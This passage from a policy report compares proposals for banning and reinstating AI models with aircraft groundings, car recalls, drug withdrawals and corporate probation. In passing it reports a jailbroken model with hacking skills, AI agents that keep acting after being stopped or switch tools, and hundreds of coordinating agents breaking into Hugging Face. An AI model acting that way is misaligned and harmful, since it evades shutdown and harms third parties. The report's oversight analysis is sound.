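Separate certificates would avoid one injustice in the Pip case, where the hotel assistant went offline because of a fault that nobody had found in it. However, the authority would have to deal with each use of a faulty model separately. The scoring also needs work. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, yet requires a high score for approval, so the rule makes sense only if a higher score means lower risk. It is also far from clear how anyone would measure alignment to the nearest point.

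Saparning addresses the concern that companies would satisfy such a system with paperwork. Applicants would have to submit real logs and test results, and a cryptographic fingerprint would reveal any later change to them. The fingerprint is useful in a dispute about what the authority knew when it approved a model, but it does not show that the tests were good.

### Orders that expire

Perez comes closest to specifying how a ban should end. He wants emergency legislation that lets the responsible agency order an interruption when it is necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. In each order, the agency would have to give its reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, set the conditions for resuming it, and name who may certify that the developer has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Those affected could get a prompt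 review.

His orders would go to the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry requests from an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) to its tools. He chose them because an agent can carry on after it is stopped in one place. If the developer halts the model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect, and if a customer cuts off one tool, the agent may find another. Everyone needed to carry out a stop would have to agree on a plan before deployment. A ban on a named chatbot is simpler, but the rules on reasons, expiry and resumption would suit it equally well.

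Under Perez's rule, orders would expire unless the government justified them again. Officials would have had to do so for the June order against Anthropic within a short time, though he does not specify how long. An order could lapse before a difficult repair is finished, so he would allow renewal, which should be easy to obtain if the fault is still there.

Spreading the power to stop AI systems across many companies also gives impostors more opportunities, since a system that obeys anyone who sounds official is easy to hijack. Perez responds that companies must authenticate every command and check the sender's authority to give it, using mechanisms the AI system cannot disable.

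He would also give more weight to evidence from businesses that use a model, since they often notice harm before its developer does. If these businesses gave EU authorities credible evidence, the authorities would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would gain enforceable rights to inspect models and safety cases and to contest the findings. He leaves open whether outside certification should be compulsory. Connecticut will try a voluntary version from 2027 to 2030, with up to five approved organisations checking whether models meet standards for reducing risk.

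The fullest advice on the standard for a model's return is three years old and addresses developers instead of governments. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a company should respond when a model it has released proves dangerous. The company can restrict users, limit how often they use the model, disable features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. In one hypothetical case, people use a model to run agents that try to destabilise a small country. The company brings back an hourly limit on use for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after finding the culprits and adding controls.

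O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, before a dangerous model comes back. They set an "extremely high bar" for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, but they don't quantify it. If the company can't find a reliable fix, they say it should consider alternatives such as retiring the model. They exclude open-weight models, for which they think such restrictions are largely unenforceable.

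They admit that a company that pulls its model may fall behind less careful rivals. They propose a common approach across the industry and contracts that prepare customers for interruptions. For instance, a developer that promises constant service should include an exception for emergencies, so that it is not under pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon. This eases pressure from customers, but a voluntary industry standard is weakest when a competitor ignores it.

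### Companion chatbots and Grok

Brookings proposes regulating companion chatbots the way governments regulate medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its bot stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Bots already on the market would face recall, and monitoring would continue after launch. US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. Brookings would have them look at the software's actual effect on health.

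On this view, the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would keep minors away from bots that simulate human relationships, counts as a recall from the children's market. The CHAT Act does not, because children could still have access if their parents consented.

Opponents see such measures as paternalistic and worry about losing useful technology. Brookings replies that the measures are recalls, not bans, and that governments have long used recalls to protect health. It adds that most recalls are voluntary in practice, because companies are more careful when a government has the power to force one. This is a good answer to the charge of prohibition, but it is less convincing about what companies would have to prove. A company can test whether its bot encourages self-harm, but showing that the bot does not displace human relationships could take years of research, and a strict regulator might keep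 every bot off the market in the meantime.

California's PAUSE Act, which the state did not enact, would have paused a chatbot's conversation with one user rather than banning a model. If a user twice showed credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the signs in context and decided what to do. The operator could not have described the pause to the user as a punishment. Unusually, the bill specified what would trigger a pause, who would review it and how the chatbot could resume. Perez objects that the moderator would have worked for the operator, so the firm would have kept control of the decision.

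US federal agencies can stop using Grok without a new law. In *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, Branch, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, points to government guidance that agencies should stop using an AI system when new evidence reveals risks they can't adequately reduce. Branch considers the sexualised images of women and children such evidence, and thinks agencies should have suspended Grok until xAI could credibly demonstrate "safety, accountability, and control". He calls this ordinary risk management, not a penalty.

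Branch answers three objections. The first is that a suspension would hold back American innovation, and he replies that it concerns one system with a record of serious failures. The second is that it would censor a product that conservatives like, and he says that agencies regularly drop suppliers for poor safety or performance. The third is that singling out Grok is unfair because every language model has flaws, and he argues that risks in other models do not excuse Grok's failures.

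That last reply is right about blame, but whether a ban would do any good still depends partly on how the model compares with others. If other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, as Anthropic said, removing it protected nobody. An agency that replaced Grok with a model that refused to make such images would have achieved something. Branch also treats a partial fix as further proof that xAI's standards are too low. No filter is perfect, so an agency that applied this literally might never take Grok back.

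### One model or a whole class

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments. In its response to the June order, which Perez quotes, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic thereby concedes that some bans would be legitimate, though its request can be discounted as a complaint from a company that had just lost its best product. But officials may regard the technical facts as secret, as they did in June. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could partly address this problem, because a government could publish a severity level without publishing the method of attack.

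Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A model could be banned without having harmed anyone, and better safeguards would not allow its return if it still had the forbidden traits. As the article's title indicates, Reason mainly objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

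Public Citizen and other nonprofits are seeking a similar result in court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They want to block further development of the most advanced models rather than address a fault in one model already on sale.

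### Putting the parts together

None of the proposals for single models sets a fixed-term ban on a named model followed by probation. The nearest American example is the court order against Rite Aid, which banned the company from using facial recognition for five years and set conditions for afterwards. A similar law for AI models would have to borrow from several sources. It could take rules on preserving evidence and verifying a shutdown from the AI Kill Switch Act, which has the best ones; the expiry date, conditions for resuming and named certifier from Perez; testing before return from O'Brien and colleagues; and conditional approval, which could serve as probation, from Saparning. Hadfield's proposed duty on buyers would help to enforce the ban.

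In the table, a dash means that the proposal leaves the question open.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How long | To return | Who certifies | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework | — | Independent oversight body | — | — | — | — |
| Risk evaluation bill | Developer does not take part in tests | Automatic, by law | Until it takes part | Taking part | — | — |
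| SB 1047 | Conditions in the developer's plan | Developer | — | — | — | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | — | — | — | — |
| PAUSE Act (one conversation) | Two signs of crisis in 72 hours | Automatic, by law | Until review | Review in context | Operator's moderator | Moderator chooses |
| Suspended registration | "Significant enough" risk | Registry | — | — | — | — |
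| Deployment certificates | Incident, changed behaviour or new law | Certifying authority | — | Scores above the thresholds | Certifying authority | Conditions such as extra logging |
| Expiring emergency orders | Serious, imminent harm | Responsible agency | Short, renewable | Conditions in the order | Named in the order | — |
| Deployment corrections | Developer's own thresholds | Developer | Until fixed | Extensive testing, very high bar | Developer, ideally with outsiders | Continued monitoring |
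| Companion chatbot recall | Bot is unsafe | Regulator | Until redesigned | Proof of safety | Regulator | Monitoring on the market |
| Grok in federal agencies | Risk that agencies cannot reduce | Agencies | Until review is complete | Baseline safety and control | — | Continuous evaluation |
| Anthropic's statutory process | Unsafe deployment | Government | — | — | — | — |

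## How do grounded aircraft, recalled cars and withdrawn medicines return to use?

Most proposals for banning an AI model include no conditions for its return, but regulators of aircraft, cars and medicines have spent decades deciding whether dangerous products are fit for use again. The table gives the dates of five American cases.

| Product | Fault | Halted | Allowed back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
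| Boeing 737 MAX | Software could push the nose down because of one bad sensor reading | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | Software, wiring, pilot training |
| Boeing 787 | Batteries overheated | 16 January 2013 | 26 April 2013 | Battery design, with a steel enclosure |
| Tesla Autosteer | Weak checks on drivers' attention | Never | – | Software, from 12 December 2023 |
| Lotronex (alosetron) | Bowel damage | 28 November 2000 | 7 June 2002 | Who could take it, and the dose |
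| Tysabri (natalizumab) | Rare brain infection | 28 February 2005 | 5 June 2006 | Who could take it, and monitoring |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, responded by adding a procedure to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, started moving by itself. The software was not changed. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

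The FAA took three more days to ground the aircraft. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said "we would not take action until we had data", according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The data came from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), was based on "the possibility of a shared cause". Officials had a well-founded suspicion but had not yet proved a defect.

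Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to a storage or repair base, and Boeing could get permission for test flights. The order set no return date and would last until the FAA found it was no longer necessary. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge it in court.

Investigators traced the crashes to a program called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the aircraft climbs too steeply into the oncoming air. A sensor measures that angle. If a single sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down again and again. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) lists the repairs:

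- Boeing replaced the flight control software completely. The new version compares two sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS can act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and never so strongly that the pilot cannot counter it with the control column alone.
- Airlines had to separate some of the wiring, install a warning for when the sensors disagree, and make a test flight with each plane before it carried passengers.

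Proving that the repairs worked took much longer than designing them. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), Boeing and the agency continued until August 2020 to test how the software handled failures. Crews from four airlines tried the new system in December 2019, FAA staff audited how Boeing had written the code, and a week of certification flights followed in the summer. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped test the pilot training on crews with varied experience. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours.

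The FAA took public comments on the repairs before approving them and received about 230 submissions. Some commenters, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, questioned whether the aircraft should keep MCAS at all, and some wanted more backup for it. The FAA replied that a 737 MAX can fly and land safely with MCAS switched off, so MCAS does not have to keep working after every failure. Even people who disagreed could see the reasoning and engineering standard behind that answer, while Anthropic's customers had nothing comparable in June 2026.

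The FAA lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX after twenty months. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) still required US airlines to repair each plane and train their pilots before flying passengers. The agency also inspected every newly built 737 MAX in person, a job it often leaves to the manufacturer, and approved each US airline's training programme.

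The FAA, which judged the repair, had also approved the original design. Flying reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review, alleging that the agency was too close to Boeing. The FAA's main answer was to bring in outsiders. One panel consisted of experts, some from NASA and the Air Force, who had played no part in the original certification. The aircraft could not return until they were satisfied on every point they considered essential. Another panel included aviation authorities from nine foreign jurisdictions. US officials had also tested Claude Fable 5 before its release, but no outside panel publicly reviewed their judgement of its repair.

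### Returning the 787 without knowing the cause

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), the FAA order that grounded the 787, also set no return date. A US airline could not fly a 787 until it had modified the battery system, or taken other action, by a method the agency approved.

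When the aircraft returned in April, the FAA (2013) acknowledged that investigators had not found the cause of either failure. It relied instead on three layers of protection. Boeing insulated each battery cell to make a failure less likely, added insulation between the cells to stop a failure from spreading, and sealed the battery in a steel enclosure meant to contain a fire whatever its cause, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the plane.

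The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, later blamed a short circuit inside a cell of the Boston battery. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* also faults Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the problem during certification. FlightGlobal reports that Japanese investigators never identified a specific cause for the other failure.

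The 787 is a more useful precedent for AI than the 737 MAX, because developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaves. If regulators insisted on a full explanation, many banned models would never return. A classifier that blocks harmful replies does a similar job to the steel box around the 787's battery. Unlike the box, however, a classifier has to withstand users' deliberate attempts to get round it, and it can block only the harmful replies it recognises.

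Before the 787 entered service, Boeing expected one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two happened within the first 100,000, according to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*. Two failures are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that Boeing's estimate was too low by a factor of a hundred or more. An AI model that passes its laboratory tests could also fail more often in use than predicted, which is a reason to supervise it after its return.

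### Updating cars while people drive them

A car recall seldom takes the cars off the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autosteer in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stopped emergency vehicles. Autosteer helps with steering, but the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls did too little to ensure this. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

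Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but would recall 2,031,220 cars to resolve the matter. Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver, and suspended Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Owners did not have to bring their cars in and could keep using Autosteer until the update arrived.

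This is the closest match to patching a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. In both cases the company can change the product without customers returning anything, and the regulator has to find out afterwards whether the change worked. A hosted model is even easier to update, because the developer can replace it for everyone at once. The Tesla update had to reach each car separately, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 24,000 cars, just over 1 per cent, still lacked it two years later.

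A high installation rate does not mean that the repair worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update and disappointing results in its own first tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and drivers could easily turn it off. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. If an AI company changed its models every few weeks, a regulator would constantly find it hard to tell which change was the repair.

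Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer match in another way, because an AI system drives them. Some had illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025 and recalled the vehicles the next month. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replies that it has received no citation over a school bus since March. If so, later changes may have fixed what the recall did not, though violations that nobody saw would not have led to citations.

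Remote repairs do work for some faults. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA closed a case about a power steering fault in about 376,000 Teslas, which the company had addressed with a software update. Voltage problems and stress on a circuit board caused that fault, so engineers knew exactly what the update had to do. Autosteer's problem was how drivers behave, and Waymo's was how its software handles street scenes. Most chatbot faults are more like these two, so a regulator should expect the first patch to be incomplete.

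Patching a model while people use it, rather than halting it, spares the hotel assistant in the Pip example and everyone else who has no complaint, but it exposes users to the fault until the repair works. NHTSA took 28 months to go from opening its investigation to a recall, and Autosteer was available throughout.

### Two medicines that came back without being repaired

Both medicines returned chemically unchanged, because a drug company cannot remove a side effect from a molecule the way Boeing could rewrite its software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed them back because it had new evidence about which patients benefited and how much risk those patients faced.

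The FDA approved Lotronex in February 2000 to treat irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. By November the agency had reviewed 49 cases of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and 21 cases of severe constipation. Some patients had died. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug after talks with the FDA about restricting it.

Many patients then asked for Lotronex back, and some told the FDA that nothing else had let them lead a normal life. The company submitted further analysis of its trials, and an advisory committee supported a restricted return. The danger remained. About three in 1,000 women in the trials had developed ischaemic colitis within six months, but the FDA now weighed that risk against the benefit to the worst affected women, for whom other treatments had failed. It approved the drug for them alone, at half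 the original starting dose. Patients had to sign an agreement, and doctors had to declare themselves qualified to prescribe it. Critics thought this too weak because doctors were vouching for their own qualifications.

Biogen Idec and Elan suspended Tysabri, their treatment for multiple sclerosis, three months after it went on sale. Two patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Both had been taking Tysabri with another drug that acts on the immune system. A third case soon emerged in a patient with Crohn's disease.

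The companies had specialists examine more than 3,000 people who had taken Tysabri in trials. The specialists found no further confirmed cases of PML, which put the risk at about one in 1,000 after a year and a half of treatment. By then, two-year results showed that the drug cut relapses by about two-thirds. The FDA let it return in June 2006, generally for patients who had done badly on other treatments and who would take it on its own. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to join a monitoring programme, and nurses had to check for symptoms before each dose.

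Several hundred more cases of PML followed worldwide, but doctors also learned to predict the risk. Since 2012 a blood test has shown which patients have been exposed to the virus that causes PML, so those in most danger can choose another treatment. The monitoring therefore helped to improve the conditions as well as enforce them.

An AI developer could copy the search for hidden cases by checking stored conversations for signs of the fault, if it had kept them and privacy law allowed it. The staged return of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is a precedent in AI for readmitting a product for some users first. The comparison with medicines works best for a product like Pip, which mainly endangers the person using it. A patient can accept a risk of PML for the sake of her own health, but a signed agreement with a cyberattacker would not protect the victims, who have not accepted any risk.

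### Should the law treat a model as a product?

The argument for treating an AI model like an aircraft is that each has a maker who designed it, profits from it and can change it, while the people who use it cannot inspect it. The FAA issues a repair directive when an unsafe condition is likely to exist in other products of the same design. Copies of a model fit that test better than aircraft do, because every copy has exactly the same parameters.

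Opponents reply that a model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users type, and that its output is language, which the law usually treats differently from a faulty brake. US courts have started to decide how this distinction applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Her ruling is hard to apply to a chatbot like Pip, whose defect is what it writes.

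Even if a model is a product, it may lack things that helped regulators in the cases above.

| | Aircraft | US cars | Medicines | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined product | Certified design | Model and software version | Fixed compound and dose | Weights, but versions change often |
| Known use | Flight within tested limits | Driving | Approved conditions | Open-ended |
| Independent investigator | Yes | For selected crashes | Advisory panels only | None with legal powers |
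| Approval before sale | Yes | No | Yes | Not required by US law |

**Defining the product** is probably the easiest problem. A regulator can record a fingerprint of the weights and treat any change as a new version, much as Boeing's replacement software got a new part number. Deciding which products share the fault is harder. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX and left other airliners flying, whereas the US government halted deepwater drilling across the industry after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. If every leading model is vulnerable to the same kind of jailbreak, banning only one looks arbitrary.

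A model is also often a component of someone else's product, like the battery in the Boeing 787. The FAA grounded the 787 because its battery was dangerous, but did not have to ban lithium batteries everywhere. By the same reasoning, a regulator should act against a single service if the danger comes from how that service uses the model, and against the model itself only if the fault appears wherever people use it.

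The most serious objection to the analogy is that **nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot to do**, so nobody can test it all. By contrast, FAA rules require a manufacturer to test an airliner across the whole range of angles at which it might fly, and to show that it can still land after any single failure. Some chatbot users also try to cause failures on purpose.

Those who favour the comparison have two good answers. First, regulators already deal with uses that the maker did not intend. Doctors prescribe medicines for unapproved conditions, and the Tesla recall was about foreseeable misuse. Second, a regulator can narrow the question. It needs to show only that Pip-3 no longer encourages self-harm, not that the model is safe for everything. Saparning's proposal to certify each use separately would narrow the question further. These answers work for a known fault in a known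 setting, but they are weaker for a jailbroken model with general hacking skills, where officials fear uses that nobody has yet tried.

**Independent investigation** is missing for AI because governments have not set it up. The NTSB could criticise the FAA as well as Boeing because it answered to neither. The closest AI equivalent so far is an independent investigation, cited by Perez, that researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first account was of a single system going astray, but their findings and OpenAI's own technical report described about 1,200 agents communicating and 700 joining the attack. This is a strong argument for outside investigators, but private groups cannot force a company to hand over evidence. A legislature could give a public body that power without deciding whether a model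 is a product.

The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, can force a recall even though it gives cars no **prior approval**. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks afterwards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service on 3 September 2026, and that NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day. States can also require their own permits, and California suspended those of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

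Approval before sale gives the regulator a standard for deciding when a product can return. The FAA could check the repaired 737 MAX against the written rules that every airliner must meet and identify which ones it now met. NHTSA had no such rule for how closely Autosteer should monitor a driver, and it was still arguing with Tesla about the remedy after two million cars had received it. A regulator that bans an AI model today would also lack a standard, and would have to write one while the developer waited.

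## What do licence suspension and corporate probation add?

A regulator can also act against whoever holds the permission to make or run a product, rather than the product itself. This lets it respond to problems that no software update can fix, such as a company misleading officials. It also adds punishment, which is not the purpose of a recall. California had complaints about both the product and the company when it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business.

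### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. According to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) issued by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the later movement from another agency and received the rest of the footage ten days after the meeting. Cruise initially said it had shown officials the full video.

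The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October because the vehicles were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had to stop commercial driverless service until it showed that it had corrected "the deficiencies that caused the suspension". It could request a hearing within five days, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days, but the suspension stayed in force while Cruise waited.

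The California DMV wrote in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that "there is no set time for a suspension." It gave Cruise the steps for reinstatement but did not include them in the statement. It suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing but let the company keep testing with a safety driver. The developer of a banned model would need a similar exception, because it cannot prove that a repair works if nobody may run the model.

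Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November to change how they behaved after a collision, but restoring officials' trust took longer. A year later the company admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise never regained its California driverless permits.

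The suspension probably contributed to General Motors' decision to give up on the business, since Cruise lost more than a year while its rival Waymo expanded. But General Motors might have given up anyway, as the business had already cost it billions. When a suspension ends only on proof, the company may stop paying for the work before it has that proof, and the product may disappear for good without any official having decided that it should.

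### Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve's restriction on Wells Fargo lasted much longer, but the bank survived it. In February 2018, after a scandal over the bank's sales practices, the Fed barred it from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank expected the cap to reduce its profit that year by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, 2018).

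The Fed's order required Wells Fargo to have its improvements to governance and risk management reviewed twice, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*. Outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to carry out the first review, and the cap would stay until that review satisfied the Fed. Experts had to review the improvements again once they had become part of the bank's normal operations.

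The first review was due by 30 September 2018, less than eight months after the order. The Fed did not lift the cap until June 2025, after it had examined the outside reviews and made its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order remained until March 2026, when the Fed found that the bank had shown its new programme to be effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

An AI regulator could copy this sequence by allowing a model back once tests show that the repair works, and ending probation only once the repair has held up in ordinary use. It could also consider a restriction like the Fed's, which put pressure on the bank without cutting off existing customers. A ban on new accounts would do much the same for a chatbot, but it would not be enough for Pip, the companion chatbot in the invented case, because its existing users are the people in danger.

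Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the cap an "unprecedented punishment", although the Fed's stated aim was to stop the bank from expanding until it could do so safely. Shareholders lost money whether or not the cap was meant as punishment. If it had cost the bank as much in each of its seven years as the bank estimated for the first, the total would have been more than $2 billion.

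### Probation for doctors and companies

Professional boards and criminal courts often let someone keep working under supervision. When California's medical board puts a doctor on probation, it typically revokes her licence and then suspends the revocation, so she can practise as long as she keeps to the terms. Companies convicted of federal crimes can receive probation too. Many others avoid a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges while the company reforms. Ford and Hess (2009) explain that these agreements typically require the company to end the wrongdoing and improve its compliance programme.

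| Who is supervised | Usual length | Typical terms | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor on probation in California | Five years for many offences | Practice monitor, courses, quarterly reports | The board can carry out the revocation |
| Company on US federal probation | One to five years for a felony | Compliance programme, reports to the court, inspections | The court can extend the term up to the maximum, add conditions or resentence |
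| Company with a deferred prosecution agreement | Often about three years | Reforms, cooperation, sometimes a monitor | Prosecutors can bring the original charges |

Under California's rules for doctors, long periods when a doctor isn't practising do not count towards her probation, because nobody can learn from them how she practises. Without a similar rule, Pip's developer could serve its year of probation by barely offering the chatbot, then relaunch it widely when the conditions end.

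A corporate monitor is an outsider who checks a company's reforms and reports to the authorities. The company pays the monitor, and the reports rarely become public. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Veronica Root Martinez observes that most monitors are lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the failure was in engineering. A lawyer could check whether an AI developer reports incidents on time, but would need specialists to judge whether a classifier works.

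Boeing's case suggests that breaching a deferred prosecution agreement is less dangerous than it should be, given that the company has usually admitted the facts prosecutors would need for a conviction. In 2021 Boeing signed a three-year agreement over what it had told the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached it. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the government settled for another agreement that spared the company prosecution.

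Prosecutors have reason to hesitate because convicting a large company can hurt employees and pension savers who did nothing wrong. A regulator would face a similar difficulty if hospitals and government departments came to rely on a model during its probation. A more successful return would make the model harder to ban again. The Commerce Department would face the same problem in using the power it reserved to reimpose controls on Anthropic.

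### Do monitors prevent further offences?

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied 193 agreements that the US Justice Department made with listed companies between 2001 and 2019 in place of prosecution. About a third required a monitor. The researchers compared the number of violations of all kinds, from bribery to pollution, at companies with and without a monitor, before, during and after the monitor's term.

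Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations while the monitor was there, or 8 to 12 fewer per company, against an average of 46 over the whole period. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. The companies' commitment to ethics and compliance also improved and then faded, judging by the language managers used when answering investors' questions.

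Prosecutors were more likely to assign monitors to companies with more severe offences, so Gallo and colleagues repeated the comparison among companies with similar governance and agreement terms, and the result held. They also checked whether regulators were looking less closely while a monitor was present, and found no drop in environmental inspections. However, every company in the study had an agreement with prosecutors, so the results show what a monitor adds but not whether the agreements themselves reduce offending.

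*Forced Remediation*, a study of monitors in enforcement actions over corporate misconduct, reports more favourable results. Monitors with specific duties to oversee accounting were associated with a better corporate culture and more credible financial reports. Companies under them were also more likely to correct their past accounts. Such corrections can mean that more errors are being found. A regulator should likewise expect reported incidents to rise at first when a model returns under close supervision, and should not treat the rise alone as a breach.

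Gallo and colleagues found that changes in ethics and compliance lasted longer when monitors had done similar work before or stayed longer. That favours experienced evaluators and a probation longer than Pip's single year. But monitors' direct costs were roughly 2 per cent of the companies' net income, and the companies innovated less, as measured by patents, even after the monitor left.

It should help that a model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, whereas a company's employees can slip back into old habits. But the developer can loosen a classifier after users complain about too many refusals, or replace the model with a new version. The monitor therefore needs to check the developer's changes as well as the model's answers.

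### A fixed term or a term that ends on proof

A fixed term ends on a date set in advance, while a proof-based term ends once the developer has shown that the fault is gone. Suppose Pip earns its developer $10 million a month. A fixed six-month ban costs the company $60 million in lost revenue however quickly it repairs the model. If the ban ends on proof, a company that proves the repair in two months loses only $20 million. The company could therefore justify spending up to $10 million to finish a month sooner.

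A fixed term is better suited to punishment and deterrence, because the developer knows the penalty for an offence beforehand and cannot escape it with a quick patch. A court can also match the length of the term to the degree of blame. But time alone does not repair a model, because its weights do not change in storage, whereas a doctor suspended for six months might reflect on her mistakes.

A ban that lasts until the developer proves the fault is repaired protects users better, but its length depends on how hard the repair is. A careless developer might return within days if its model is easy to repair, while a careful one could be kept out for a year by an obscure fault. Developers also have an incentive to pass the test in the quickest way, which may not be the safest for users.

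Both kinds of ban can discourage a developer from reporting a fault that only it knows about. Suppose Pip's developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that outsiders will discover the fault, and that a ban will cost $60 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $24 million, while reporting the fault costs the full $60 million. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would need an additional penalty for concealment of more than $90 million, since 40 per cent of $150 million is $60 million. If it halved the ban for developers that came forward, an additional penalty of just over $15 million would be enough.

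A regulator can easily reward honesty by halving a fixed-term ban. If a ban lasts until there is proof that the model has been repaired, shortening it would let an unrepaired model back, so the reward has to be something other than a shorter ban. Prosecutors already seem to offer such a reward, since Gallo and colleagues found that companies that disclosed their own wrongdoing were less likely to receive a monitor.

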